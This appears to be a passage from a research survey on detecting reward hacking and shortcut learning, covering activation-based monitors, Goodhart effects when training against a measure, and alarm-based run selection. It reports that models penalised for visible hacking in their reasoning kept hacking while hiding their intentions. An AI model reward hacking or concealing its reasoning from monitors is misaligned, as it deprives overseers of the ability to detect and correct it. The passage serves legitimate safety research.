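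### Early in an answer

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) monitors finished models as they write an answer. The signal can therefore appear early in an answer, but it doesn't show when in training the reward hacking began.

Three language models were each fine-tuned in two versions, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. Sparse autoencoders turned the activations into features, and a linear classifier learned to tell the two versions apart from those features. The monitor averages the classifier's output over the words of an answer. The signal was strongest near the start of the model's written reasoning in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen, so the monitor could not always give an early warning, even within a single answer.

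The researchers then tested versions whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The signal generally grew with that share. This suggests that the monitor could also track a model across checkpoints, although a model trained on fewer hacks is not the same as one at an earlier training step. The monitor may also rely on a shortcut itself, because its classifier learned which version of the model was writing and could be picking up differences in style between the two sets of training data. Comparing checkpoints with those of a model trained on honest answers in the same style would help rule this out.

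### Training against the alarm

If a high value of some measure reliably indicates a shortcut, an obvious next step is to add the measure to the loss so that training keeps it low. But gradient descent can lower the measure either by reducing the network's reliance on the shortcut or by changing the network so that the measure no longer tracks that reliance. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

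Reward hacking is a well-known example. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) could detect hacking in programming tasks by reading the model's written reasoning. When training also penalised signs of hacking in that reasoning, models could learn to keep hacking without writing down their intentions. The survey recommends measuring a network's internal structure, which should be harder to get around than measuring its output.

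Internal measures can fail in the same way, though. Gerigk and colleagues penalized robot models' attention to the image. This raised language share above 90% in every model they tested, which should have meant that the instruction determined the models' actions. The shortcut rate was still 68% for π0 and 79% for π0.5, a related model.

Singh added an entanglement penalty to the loss. For Llama with the capitals cue, entanglement fell by 74%, from 0.28 to 0.07, but the accuracy gap fell by only a third, from 30 to 20 points. Judged by entanglement alone, the cue would have seemed nearly harmless. The penalty did seem to help, but all four gains Singh reports for capitals and word overlap, on two models and two tasks, are exactly 10.0 points. That is an unlikely coincidence, so the size of the benefit needs checking.

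Using an alarm only to choose between runs puts less pressure on it, but runs with undetected shortcuts can still get through. Suppose 80 of 100 runs learn a shortcut and an alarm catches 90% of them with no false alarms. Discarding the flagged runs leaves 28, of which 8 (29%) have an undetected shortcut. Repeating the test would not help if it misses the same shortcuts each time. A separate test not used in training or selection might catch them, just as the crossed trials revealed what language share had missed.
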